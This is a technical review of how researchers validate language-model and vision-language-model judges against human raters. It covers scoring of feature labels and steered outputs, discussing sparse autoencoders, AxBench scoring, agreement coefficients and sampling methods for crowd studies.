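# Agreement between human raters and vision-language model judges in scoring interpretability labels and steering outputs

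## Labels, steered outputs and the judges that score them

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Researchers often claim that some internal part of a network stands for a concept, such as polar bears, or that strengthening that part makes the network write about polar bears. Someone must then check the claim by looking at images or reading text. Increasingly, researchers give this work to a language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. A model that scores items in place of a human rater is called a judge. To defend a judge's scores, researchers ask people to rate a sample of the same items and report how well the two sets of ratings agree.

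### One feature from start to finish

When a network processes an image or a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a direction, unit or region in the space of these activations that researchers treat as one thing to interpret. Single neurons often make poor features because one neuron may respond to unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) shows a neuron in the image-and-text model CLIP that responds to both mobile phones and rulers. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few features in a large learned set. Its first half turns the activations into a much longer list of mostly zeros, and its second half uses the nonzero entries to reconstruct them. Each entry in the longer list corresponds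 to one direction, which is the feature.

To label a feature in an SAE attached to a VLM, researchers run a large collection of images through the network and keep those on which the feature responds most strongly, called its top activations. In an invented example, these are five photographs of polar bears, on ice, in water and in a zoo. A labeller, which is a model instructed to describe what the examples have in common, receives the photographs and returns a short text, the label "polar bears". *Through the LENS* (Kachko, Lapid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar real case, using regions of activation space instead of SAE directions. One region in the model Qwen3-VL-8B had top image patches and top text snippets that both concerned polar bears, and the labeller described it accordingly.

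At this point the label is a guess from a handful of examples. To score it, a judge might receive the label with new images, only some of which activate the feature, and decide whether the label fits each one. The label scores well if the judge's answers match the feature's responses. The same test works on text. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), the scoring model decides whether each excerpt contains at least one token (a word or piece of a word) on which the feature would fire if the label were right.

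A good label still leaves open whether the network makes any use of the feature when it produces an answer. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the activations during generation so as to push the output toward the concept. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, write the operation as

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the activation at one layer, v is the direction and α is the steering strength. A larger α pushes harder, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Other studies use α for something slightly different. Pach and colleagues fix the feature's own activation at the value α, while Kachko and colleagues move the activation a fraction α of the way toward the centre of a region. A strength of 0.8 in one paper and 100 in another therefore cannot be compared directly.

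Pach and colleagues showed the VLM LLaVA a blank white image, asked it for a short love poem and raised the activation of a single SAE feature whose top images showed pencils. LLaVA first wrote a love poem that mentioned the colour white. As α rose, the poem took on more qualities of pencils until it was only about pencils. Steering the invented feature would ideally move the text toward polar bears in a similar way, though at very high strengths the text would probably become incoherent.

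A judge then scores the steered output. Many later studies of steered text borrow their scoring scheme from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares ways of controlling a text model. Its judge is a language model that reads only text. It gives each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well the response incorporates the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean, a kind of average that low values pull down sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. A response that repeats "polar bear" forty times thus scores 0 overall, however much of the concept it contains. The rubrics in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) keep this scheme but reword it, including a note that an abrupt ending is not a defect, since generation stops after a fixed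 number of tokens.

Scoring steered images requires a judge that accepts images as input. Zeng and colleagues steered models that generate both images and text, and used Gemini 3.7 Flash to judge both. The judge received a steered and an unsteered output, unlabeled and in random order, and chose the one that showed more of a concept such as happiness. Because this method compares two outputs, it measures a shift toward the concept, not how much of the concept the steered output contains.

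Kachko and colleagues steered VLMs and scored the text they produced with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model without image input. They call the results "VLM-judge scores", which can mislead readers, because agreement between these scores and human ratings is evidence about a text-only judge.

### Labeller, selector and judge

Besides writing labels and scoring items, a model may act as a selector, choosing which features the researchers test. Kachko and colleagues used models for all of these jobs, and their paper calls each model a judge. A VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote the labels. A language model then read the labels and picked 100 features for steering at each layer, with instructions to prefer concrete concepts whose presence in a short text would be easy to determine. The prompt's example of a good label was "Medical procedures and surgical instruments", and its example of a bad one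 was "Various patterns and designs". After steering, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored the resulting text.

Human ratings of the steered text test only the judge model. People and the judge could agree perfectly on which outputs are about polar bears, but neither has looked at the top activations, so their agreement doesn't show that "polar bears" was the right label. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found features that respond to the background of a picture but were labelled with the animal in front of it. The labeller described one set of top images as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". When the researchers steered the same feature while the VLM viewed a blank image, the VLM described a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. A perfect judge using the first label would mark an output full of branches as a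 failure.

Results for SAE steering can depend heavily on how features are chosen and labelled. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues gave SAE steering an average score of 0.165 out of 2, against 0.615 for LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning a model with less compute. They suspected that the labels partly explained the low score, because the automatic pipeline that produced them favours individual words over broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept the scoring scheme but chose and labelled features by matching them to the topic tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, had put on their own posts. For several of these sites, SAE steering then came close to the LoRA result.

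Two of their comparisons help separate the causes. Randomly chosen features with the old labels scored about as poorly in their set-up as in the original, so the set-up itself probably did not produce the gain. Features chosen by the new procedure steered better than random ones even with their old labels, so selection mattered independently of the new labels. Comparing the judge with human raters could not have revealed either effect, because the judge might have scored every output correctly. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave some outputs a concept score of 0 even though they fully matched the label, an error that better labels would not fix.

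The selector may also pass only concrete, easily recognised concepts. The steering results and the human check would then provide little evidence about the vague or abstract features it left out. The same problem can arise when the selector is a formula instead of a model. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used statistical criteria to cut roughly 416,000 SAE features in one model to about 1,400 that seemed to matter for spatial reasoning, and roughly a million in another to 711.

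### Why models took over from raters

Those totals are also the main reason for using judges. An SAE of modest size, such as the ones Ferrando and colleagues trained on image encoders, has 8,192 features, and reading the top activations for each is tedious. Steering multiplies the work, because researchers don't know in advance which strength will suit a feature. They try a range of strengths and use the scores to choose one, since too little steering has no visible effect and too much ruins the text.

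*AxBench* used 500 concepts, 10 instructions per concept and 14 steering factors, which makes 70,000 responses for one method at one layer of one model. Each response needs three scores. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), which also used a text-only judge, combined 14 strengths with 16 opening phrases, producing 224 outputs for a single concept and method.

Kachko and colleagues ran a human study alongside their automated one, which allows a direct comparison. Forty people each rated 20 outputs, giving each of the study's 80 outputs ten ratings. The automated evaluation covered 100 features at 15 strengths with eight outputs each, or 12,000 outputs, for just one layer and one choice of which tokens to steer. Collecting ten human ratings for each of those outputs would have required 6,000 people at the same workload. Larger human studies have covered narrower questions. Pach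 and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from 71 Mechanical Turk workers, who chose which of two sets of images looked more alike. They used the answers to check a computed similarity score and did not involve a model judge.

With a judge model, researchers can also rerun an evaluation after every change to a method. Human raters can still check a small sample of its scores, and how far the rest can be trusted depends on how much that sample can show.

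### Measures of agreement

Researchers usually report the result of such a check as one of four coefficients.

- Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.
- Spearman's ρ measures how closely two sets of scores put the items in the same order.
- Cohen's κ measures how far two raters agree on categories beyond what chance alone would produce.
- Krippendorff's α, which has nothing to do with the steering strength α, measures agreement beyond chance among any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing.

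Measures of agreement compare one set of ratings with another, so it is important to distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same item agree, and validity is how far a score supports the specific claim drawn from it. For example, a judge that gives a 2 to every text containing the word "bear" and a 0 to every other text is perfectly reliable, because its scores are identical on every run. But it gives full marks to "I cannot bear the cold" and none to a description of a huge white animal hunting seals on the ice, so its scores can't support the claim that a text is about polar bears.

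High reliability is easy to achieve with automated scoring. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, scoring the same explanations twice on identical inputs gave correlations of r = 0.997 on one set of excerpts and 0.995 on another. These correlations show that the procedure is stable, but they would be just as high if the scores depended on a pattern in the test data that has little to do with what the explanation says, which is the kind of shortcut the paper studies.

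### From agreement to an interpretability claim

Studies that rely on a judge tend to share a two-step argument, whether or not they state it. The first step is that the judge agrees with people on a sample, so its scores can be trusted on everything else. The second is that the claim about the feature or the steering method therefore holds.

*RouterInterp* (2026) draws a general conclusion about its judge from a limited sample. The method explains what the "experts" in a language model do, where experts are subnetworks that divide the model's work among them. Two people and a text-only judge each labelled 150 passages, six for each of 25 experts in one layer of one model. The judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, and the paper concludes that it is a "practical and reliable proxy" for human judgement. This conclusion is reasonable for similar passages,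 but applying it to other layers and models assumes that the judge's errors stay much the same.

Sometimes the human ratings used to support a judge come from another paper's experiment. In the original *AxBench* check, five people each scored 30 steered texts from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and the correlation between the judge and the people (r = 0.58) was about the same as that among the people themselves (0.57). *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which presents a later set of tests for steering methods, cites these figures to support using the same judge model with similar prompts.

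A sample can also differ from the rest by design. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) used 10 of 35 concepts in its human study of steered text, drawn after removing those related to code and mathematics so that people could read the outputs. It also excluded function words and punctuation marks, because successful steering toward a comma is hard to tell from broken text. Both decisions are sensible, but they mean that the human ratings cover none of the concepts on which a judge seems most likely to go wrong.

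The step from trustworthy scores to a claim about the model gets less attention, perhaps because it looks short. Kachko and colleagues report that human and judge scores correlate, take this as support for the automated evaluation, and conclude that their regions are interpretable and steerable units of the models they studied. However, the human raters saw only a concept and a piece of text, and judged whether the text represented the concept and read fluently. For the invented feature, the same ratings would establish that certain outputs are recognisably about polar bears. Neither the raters nor the judge were asked whether the feature represents polar bears, snow, or large white animals in general.

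## Checking a judge of concept labels against people

People can test a feature label such as "polar bears" in several ways. They can rate how well the label describes the feature's top activations. They can use the label to sort new images into those that should activate the feature and those that shouldn't, or to predict how strongly each image will activate the feature. They can also try to predict the feature's behaviour from example images, without the label. A model judge can attempt the same tasks, so researchers can compare it with people on any of them. The choice of task matters because a label can do very well on one and badly on another.

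### Rating how well a label fits the top activations

In most early crowd studies of image features, people rated how well a label fit the feature. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. It compares 20,000 common English words with a large collection of images and gives each neuron the word whose scores best follow the neuron's activations. To check the labels, Oikarinen and Weng hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw the ten images that activated a neuron most strongly and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with its label. Three workers rated each label, for up to 200 neurons in each of five layers of two image classifiers. The average rating was 3.57, between "neutral" and "agree".

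For comparison, Oikarinen and Weng gave some neurons a label drawn at random from the word list. These labels averaged 2.61 on a five-point scale rather than close to 1, and the two researchers attribute this to noise in crowd ratings. The real labels scored slightly less than one point higher. Without the random labels, readers could not tell that the bottom of the scale was almost unused.

In a smaller study, two evaluators judged whether the label for each of 500 neurons matched its ten images, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". They gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons. One answered "yes" and the other "no" for only 2.4%, so nearly all their disagreements involved a "maybe".

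Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) used much the same crowd task to test a more elaborate labeller, Describe-and-Dissect, in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. One model captions a neuron's top images, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then makes pictures for each candidate, and the labeller keeps the candidate whose pictures best activate the neuron and resemble its top images. Three workers per neuron saw the ten top images with four labels, each from a different method. They gave Describe-and-Dissect's labels an average rating of 4.15 for one network and 4.14 for another, compared with 3.67 and 3.52 for CLIP-Dissect's. They chose Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best of the four 51% and 55% of the time.

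The comparison may have slightly favoured the new method, Describe-and-Dissect, because the ten images came from its own pipeline, which adds close-up crops to the image collection. Bai and colleagues chose these images because the collection they came from includes those of the other methods. But workers were then comparing the labels with the kind of images Describe-and-Dissect had used to write its own.

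People rated the labels directly in both studies, so neither provides evidence about automated judges. However, a VLM can easily be given the same ten images and label and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, with the workers' ratings as the human reference.

Researchers can also skip the images and compare a label with a description that a person wrote for the same neuron. Bai and colleagues tried this with MILANNOTATIONS, a public collection of such descriptions, and scored the similarity of the two texts automatically. Giving every neuron the label "depictions" scored better than the real labels from any method. They suspect that the annotators disagreed so much that a vague word matched their descriptions best on average. They concluded that the collection can't serve as a standard for comparing labellers.

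### What the top activations can't show

Suppose a feature responds only to dalmatians, and a labeller calls it "dogs". Its ten top images all show dalmatians, so people and a VLM judge could both give the label full marks. But the label is too broad, because it implies that the feature also responds to poodles and greyhounds. The ten images can't reveal this error because they include no other breeds.

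A label can also be too narrow. Suppose a second feature responds to all dogs, but most strongly to dalmatians. Its top images might be the same ten photographs, and the label "dalmatians" would again get full marks, though it leaves out most of the dogs that activate the feature. Someone who sees only the top images cannot tell the two features apart.

Two standard measures separate these errors. Recall is the share of the activating images that match the label, and precision is the share of the images matching the label that activate the feature. A common summary is F1, the harmonic mean of the two. For example, a collection of 10,000 images might include 400 of dogs, 20 of them dalmatians. For the feature that responds only to dalmatians, the label "dogs" has perfect recall, since all 20 activating images show dogs. Its precision is 20 out of 400, or 5%, and its F1 is about 0.10. Simple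 accuracy would hide this low precision, because the label is wrong only for the 380 other dogs and therefore right for 96.2% of the images.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that ratings of top activations measure only recall. These ratings also leave out weaker activations, which the labels often don't fit. Oikarinen and Weng had already seen this with CLIP-Dissect when they looked at random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of a neuron's activations. The labels matched the top 0.1% quite well, but many images from the other two groups were only loosely related to the labels. Labels for colours held up better than labels for objects.

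People can also make the same mistake as the labeller. In the first layer of one network, CLIP-Dissect labelled a neuron "underwater" when it was probably responding to the colour blue, and human annotators had made the same mistake. A study that used the annotators' description as its human reference would have scored the label as correct.

### Sorting new images and predicting activations

To measure precision, researchers need images that match the label but don't activate the feature. The sorting test in the previous section, which mixes active and inactive images, can supply them. Both people and a judge can take the test, and researchers then compute precision, recall and F1 from the answers.

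The score depends heavily on which inactive images go into the mixture. In the invented collection, fewer than 4% of the images that don't activate the dalmatian feature show a dog. A test with 20 dalmatians and 20 random inactive images would contain about one other dog, and the label "dogs" would get a precision of about 95%. If the 20 inactive images were all dogs of other breeds, its precision would drop to 50%. Agreement between a judge and people also depends on the inactive images. Even a poor judge will hardly ever disagree with people about whether a teapot is a dog, so a test full of teapots produces high agreement.

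Sorting treats a feature as either on or off, though most features respond by degrees. Another test asks for a prediction of how strongly each input will activate the feature, and correlates the predictions with the real activations. Researchers first used it with language models as the predictors, on neurons in other language models. People would find it hard to guess activation values, so Oikarinen and colleagues gave them a simpler job. Workers marked whether the labelled concept was present in each image, and the researchers correlated the marks with the activations:

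r = (1/N) Σᵢ [(aᵢ − μₐ) / σₐ] · [(cᵢ − μ_c) / σ_c]

Here aᵢ is the activation on image i, and cᵢ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. N is the number of images, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set of values. The correlation is high only if the images that match the label are the ones with strong activations, so labels that are too broad or too narrow score lower. If all 20 dalmatians activated the invented feature equally, "dalmatians" would have a correlation of 1 and "dogs" a correlation of about 0.22.

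### Making the human test affordable

Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that rating every image in a large collection would cost about $600 for a single label, with three raters per image. Rating a random sample would be cheaper, but most concepts are rare. If one image in 500 shows a dalmatian, a random sample of 90 images will contain none about 84% of the time, and the ratings will be no help in judging the label.

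They used importance sampling, which shows raters the informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards. They first used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate whether the concept appears in each image. They then chose images with a probability roughly proportional to the size of the product in the formula above, with SigLIP's estimate in place of the unknown human answer. The sample therefore contains many images with strong activations that probably show the concept. To correct for this, they weighted each answer by the image's probability in a random sample divided by its probability in the actual one. For example, if an image was 50 times as likely to appear as in a random sample, its answer counts for a fiftieth as much. This method reached a similar error with about a thirtieth of the ratings.

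Raters also make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that a Mechanical Turk worker gives the wrong answer for 13% of images. When a concept is rare, that error rate means most of the images a worker marks don't show it. A worker who went through the invented collection would correctly mark about 17 of the 20 dalmatians and wrongly mark about 1,300 other images.

Averages and majority votes ignore how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues instead used Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with a prior, meaning the probability that the concept is present before anyone has voted. With an error rate of 13%, the rule comes down to

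odds after voting = odds before voting × (0.87 / 0.13)^(yes votes − no votes).

Two "yes" votes raise the probability from a prior of 1% to about 31%, or from a prior of 50% to about 98%. One "yes" and one "no" leave the prior unchanged.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested a flat prior of 1% for every image and a prior that used SigLIP's own estimate for each image. The SigLIP prior reached a similar error with about a fifth of the ratings that the other methods needed, but the result no longer depends only on human ratings. The main study had two raters per image, so when they disagreed, SigLIP's estimate became the answer. The researchers call this version a hybrid of human and model knowledge, and they also report results with the flat prior.

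Together, the two savings cut the cost by a factor of about 150. The study covered 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 90 images per pair, and cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. Nobody ran the expensive version, so the evidence that the cheaper one is accurate comes from two smaller tests, a simulation and a test with real workers on five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". From the test with real workers, the researchers expected the estimated correlations to be off by about 12% with the SigLIP prior and 16% with the flat one. The errors might well be larger for neurons with vaguer labels.

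### Labellers under the stricter test

The main study compared five labellers on 100 random neurons from each of two networks, the classifier ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). Oikarinen and colleagues also scored the labellers automatically, using only SigLIP to decide whether a concept was present. The table gives the average correlations, calculated using the flat prior for the human ratings. The human averages have standard errors of roughly 0.01 to 0.02.

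| Labeller | ResNet-50, people | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT, people | ViT, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.241 | 0.151 | 0.297 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.190 | 0.123 | 0.185 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.153 | 0.067 | 0.105 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.187 | 0.077 | 0.134 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.150 |

Describe-and-Dissect easily beat CLIP-Dissect when workers rated labels against the top activations. Here the two score about the same on ResNet-50, and CLIP-Dissect is well ahead on the ViT. Oikarinen and colleagues think that labelling methods that use only the most strongly activating images produce labels too specific to describe weaker activations. They also replaced the language model inside Describe-and-Dissect with a newer open one, and Bai and colleagues' crowd study did not include the ViT, so the two comparisons are not exactly equivalent.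 But if the explanation is right, a judge that perfectly matched the workers in the earlier studies would have given higher scores to the labels that describe the features less well overall.

The table also compares an automated scorer, SigLIP, with people. SigLIP and the workers rank the five labellers in the same order on the ViT. On ResNet-50 they agree on first and last place, but the workers rank Describe-and-Dissect second and SigLIP ranks it fourth. Oikarinen and colleagues take the stable order as evidence that scoring with SigLIP is reliable. It is fairly good evidence for ranking labellers, but much weaker evidence for scoring single labels, because errors on individual neurons can cancel out in an average over 100 of them.

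SigLIP's other roles complicate the comparison. It was used to choose the images that the workers saw, and the winning labeller, Linear Explanations, learned its labels from SigLIP's estimates, so that method's high score from SigLIP is unsurprising. Linear Explanations' first place in the human columns is more convincing, because the flat prior keeps SigLIP's estimates out of the answers and the weights correct for the choice of images. All ten human averages rose when the SigLIP prior replaced the flat one. Some of the rise may reflect less noise, and some may reflect SigLIP's own estimates.

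### Predicting the feature without a label

All of these tests depend on a label's wording, so a low score may mean that the feature is confusing or that the label is poor. Testing people without a label removes the second possibility. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people nine images that strongly activate a unit, such as a neuron or a channel, and nine that activate it least. Participants then saw two new images and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. The share of correct choices measures how well people can predict the unit's activation, and guessing gives 50%.

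The experiment covered 767 units in nine vision models, with 30 people answering for each unit. More than 1,900 participants gave over 130,000 responses, and 76,000 of those responses passed every quality check. With real photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. They did no better on newer or larger models than on GoogLeNet, which was nearly a decade old.

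Those new images came from the extreme ends of each unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with less extreme images. Performance dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of activations, and units that people had predicted well in the easy version often became hard to predict. Testing only on top activations therefore overstates how well people can predict a unit, even when the task uses no label.

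In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the participant in the experiment with a model that measures how similar two images look. The model chose whichever new image most resembled one of the unit's strongly activating examples, and the researchers checked whether people had chosen the same image. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement reached 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet-50. It was worse in the later layers, where units tend to respond to objects instead of colours and textures.

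Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed the idea into the Machine Interpretability Score in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). They used a newer similarity model, DreamSim, which its developers had fine-tuned on human judgements of how alike two images look. For each new image q, the score first computes

Δ(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating examples − average similarity to the weakly activating ones.

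If q⁺ is the image that really activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(k · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant k controls how confident the choices are, and the researchers set it using 5% of the units with human data. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of images.

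Averaged over whole models, the score correlated with the 2023 human results at r = 0.98, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.94. For individual units, both coefficients were 0.80. Averaging hides most of the errors on individual units, so the unit-level figure is the better guide to whether the score can be trusted for a particular feature. The model-level correlation also rests on only 14 data points. Some of them come from the same two models under several settings, probably the harder versions of the task, which would spread the points out and make a high correlation easier to reach.

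A correlation of 0.80 is close to the best any method could achieve with these data. Each unit's human score comes from about 30 right-or-wrong answers and would change somewhat with 30 different people. The researchers estimated that this randomness alone limits the correlation to 0.82. The remaining gap is so small that they would need more human answers to tell whether a new version of the score was better.

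Zimmermann and colleagues then ran a stricter test, using the score to make predictions before collecting any human data. In each of two models, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people to do the choice task. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units, worse on random ones and worst on the low-scoring ones. The correlation was r = 0.85 (ρ = 0.81). Taking units from both extremes tends to raise a correlation, so this figure doesn't show that the score works better than the original comparison suggested. The correct prediction for untested units is stronger evidence for the score.

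The score made it possible to examine more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. However, it measures only whether strongly activating images look different from weakly activating ones. It doesn't produce or test labels, and it was above chance even for units of an untrained network.

### Asking whether the top images look alike

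*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* uses a different label-free measure, the MonoSemanticity score. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images strongly activate the feature. The similarities come from DINOv2, an image-only model. In the Mechanical Turk study from the previous section, where people compared the top images of two features, the majority of three answers agreed with the score on 79.0% of the questions.

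That percentage depends on how far apart the two features' scores were. When the scores differed by less than 0.1, people agreed with them only 55.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. When they differed by more than 0.8, agreement rose to 93.5%. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* spread its questions evenly over differences from 0 to 0.9, and the 79.0% is an average over that range. A researcher comparing two SAEs whose feature scores differ by 0.05 on average can't rely on that average.

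Two automated scores can both agree with people and still lead to different conclusions. By the MonoSemanticity score, SAE features were much more focused than the original neurons of the same network. In an exploratory analysis, the Machine Interpretability Score did not differ systematically between a model's original units and the features of two kinds of SAE. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the analyses used different set-ups and the scores measure different things. A neuron that responds to both phones and rulers has a low MonoSemanticity score because phones and rulers look different. It could still do well on the choice task if both look more like the images that activate it strongly than those that activate it weakly. The human studies support each score for the question participants answered, but participants weren't asked whether SAEs make a network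 easier to understand.

### From these scorers to a VLM judge

None of these image studies compared a VLM judge with people. DreamSim and DINOv2 take images but no label. SigLIP is the closest to a VLM judge because it takes both an image and a label, but it returns a matching score and can't follow a rubric or explain an answer. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest using VLMs for their score in future, partly because a VLM could also describe what a unit responds to. For now, their correlations support a VLM judge only by analogy.

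Evidence on judges that follow written instructions comes from studies of text features, in which the judge sees no images. The validation of C²R, a recent method, used three annotators and 30 features. The judge's predictions matched the annotators' in 97.3% of cases, but the correlation between their scores was only r = 0.74. This can happen when most of the predictions are easy and nearly all the same.

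A similar check of a "dual-end" interpretation agent for text features covered 40 features and two annotators. The judge's scores correlated with the two annotators' scores at Spearman's ρ = 0.809 and 0.777. The annotators agreed with each other on 70% of the relation labels, a separate set of categories in the study. Percent agreement on categories and correlation between scores are on different scales, so these figures don't show whether the judge agrees with the annotators more than they agree with each other.

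Text-only studies can show whether a judge understands a label and applies it consistently. A VLM judge must do both and also find the right thing in a picture. For example, the feature in the previous section responded to branches, but its top images also showed birds. A VLM judge that notices mainly the bird will approve the wrong label, and a human rater may do the same. Text-only studies can't show how often either would make this mistake.

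## Checking a judge of steered outputs against people

Human ratings are the main standard for checking a judge of steered outputs, because whether a story is about polar bears and still makes sense depends on readers' judgment. Researchers can compare a label with the feature's recorded activations, but they have no such record for a steered output. Most studies ask the judge either to rate a single output on a scale (pointwise scoring) or to choose which of two outputs, one steered and one unsteered, shows more of the concept (paired comparison).

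### Scoring one output at a time

*AxBench* uses pointwise scoring. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of the text-only judge's ratings for the concept (c), the instruction (i) and fluency (f), each of which is 0, 1 or 2:

overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0.

The earlier example of "polar bear" repeated forty times would get 2 for the concept and 0 for fluency, and therefore 0 overall. An ordinary average would give it at least 0.67, so researchers could raise a method's score by filling every answer with the concept.

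The formula allows only five overall scores: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Suppose the judge and a human rater both give a response 2 for the concept and 2 for the instruction. If one rates its fluency at 1 and the other at 2, their overall scores are 1.5 and 2. If one rates it at 0 and the other at 1, the overall scores are 0 and 1.5, which are three times as far apart. Agreement on the overall score therefore depends heavily on whether the judge and the raters separate poor text from unusable text in the same way, and strong steering produces many outputs that are on the border between the two.

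Every score above 0 is at least 1, so the average of 0.165 that Wu and colleagues reported for SAE steering means that at most about one response in six scored above 0. A random sample of 30 such responses would contain at most about five that scored above 0, and a judge that gave 0 to everything would match the correct score on the other 25.

In *AxBench*'s small human check, the judge correlated with people about as well as they did with one another. Kachko and colleagues, who also used a text-only judge, report a correlation of 0.73 between judge and human scores over 75 steered outputs. A correlation between overall scores can't show which component ratings, such as concept or fluency, the judge gets wrong, so reporting agreement on each separately is more informative.

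### Choosing between a steered and an unsteered output

Zeng and colleagues used Gemini 3.7 Flash to judge pairs of images and pairs of texts. The two outputs in each pair come from the same prompt, but the researchers steer one toward a pole of a concept, such as "happy" on a scale from sad to happy. The judge receives the two in random order, labeled A and B, with a question that names one of the poles, and answers A, B or Tie.

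The correct answer is the steered output if the question names the pole the researchers steered toward, and the unsteered output if it names the opposite pole. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or a tie scores 0. The concept rate is the average score over 20 prompts. For example, 14 correct answers, four ties and two wrong answers give a concept rate of 0.70.

The random order guards against a judge that favours one position. If the steered output always came second and the question was always about the pole it was steered toward, a judge that always answered B would get a perfect concept rate. With a random order, that judge would be right only about half the time.

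The choice of pole in the question is also random, because steered outputs often look odd. If the question always named the pole that the researchers steered toward, a judge could score perfectly by picking the stranger output, without considering happiness. When half the questions name the opposite pole, this strategy is also right only about 50% of the time.

Choosing the pole at random gives less protection when damage resembles the concept. The eight concepts in the study include chaos (peaceful or chaotic) and cleanness (clean or dirty). A distorted image of a kitchen may look more chaotic, so the judge would choose it when asked for the more chaotic image and choose the normal one when asked for the more peaceful image. If the researchers had steered toward "chaotic", both answers would count as successes, even if steering had only broken the image. If they had steered toward "peaceful",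 both would count as failures, so a large difference in success rates between the two directions would be a warning sign.

Ties also make the concept rate harder to interpret. Under the prompt, the judge should choose A or B only if the difference is obvious at a glance. On pairs with no visible difference, a judge that followed this instruction would always answer Tie and score 0, while one that guessed between A and B would score about 0.5. A concept rate of 0.5 could therefore mean that half the outputs changed clearly or that the judge was guessing. Human answers can help distinguish these cases if the raters can also answer Tie.

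### One κ for eight concepts and two kinds of output

Zeng and colleagues gave people the same task, including the tie option, on 320 pairs outside the main evaluation. The pairs covered eight concepts and four settings, with ten pairs for each combination. The settings differed in whether the vectors were found in text or images and whether they were used to steer text or images. Three reviewers judged each pair without knowing which output was steered or how strongly.

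The researchers recoded each answer as agreement with the direction of steering, disagreement with it, or a tie. They used the majority of the three answers as the human reference and broke three-way splits at random. Cohen's κ between the judge and this reference was 0.62.

That figure is clearly better than chance, but it is hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how well the reviewers agreed with each other. If they often disagreed, 0.62 may be close to the best any judge could achieve, but if they almost always agreed, the judge was making many mistakes that a person would not. The study also assigned labels at random when reviewers split three ways, which adds to the uncertainty because no judge can predict a random label.

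The single κ also combines 160 pairs of images with 160 pairs of texts. Reading a short description and comparing two pictures are different skills, so the judge might be considerably better at one than the other. Agreement may also vary by concept. Steering toward "left" or "right" failed in almost every setting, and if both the judge and the reviewers answered Tie for most of those 40 pairs, those answers would have raised the overall agreement without testing the judge much. A separate κ for each concept would be imprecise with only 40 pairs, but 160 pairs are enough to give useful separate values for images and text.

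The judge's prompt also contained ten example pairs for each kind of output, with human answers. The researchers chose pairs on which the reviewers had agreed and spread the answers evenly across the steered output, the unsteered output and a tie. They call these examples "held-out pairs" but don't say whether any were among the 320. Even if all 20 were, and the judge repeated the human answers, excluding those pairs would lower κ only from 0.62 to about 0.59.

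The examples may matter more for showing the judge how large a difference these reviewers need before they pick a winner instead of a tie, since the prompt presents them as showing how "this rater" judges pairs. The same people probably judged both the examples and the 320 pairs, so agreement with a new group of reviewers could be lower.

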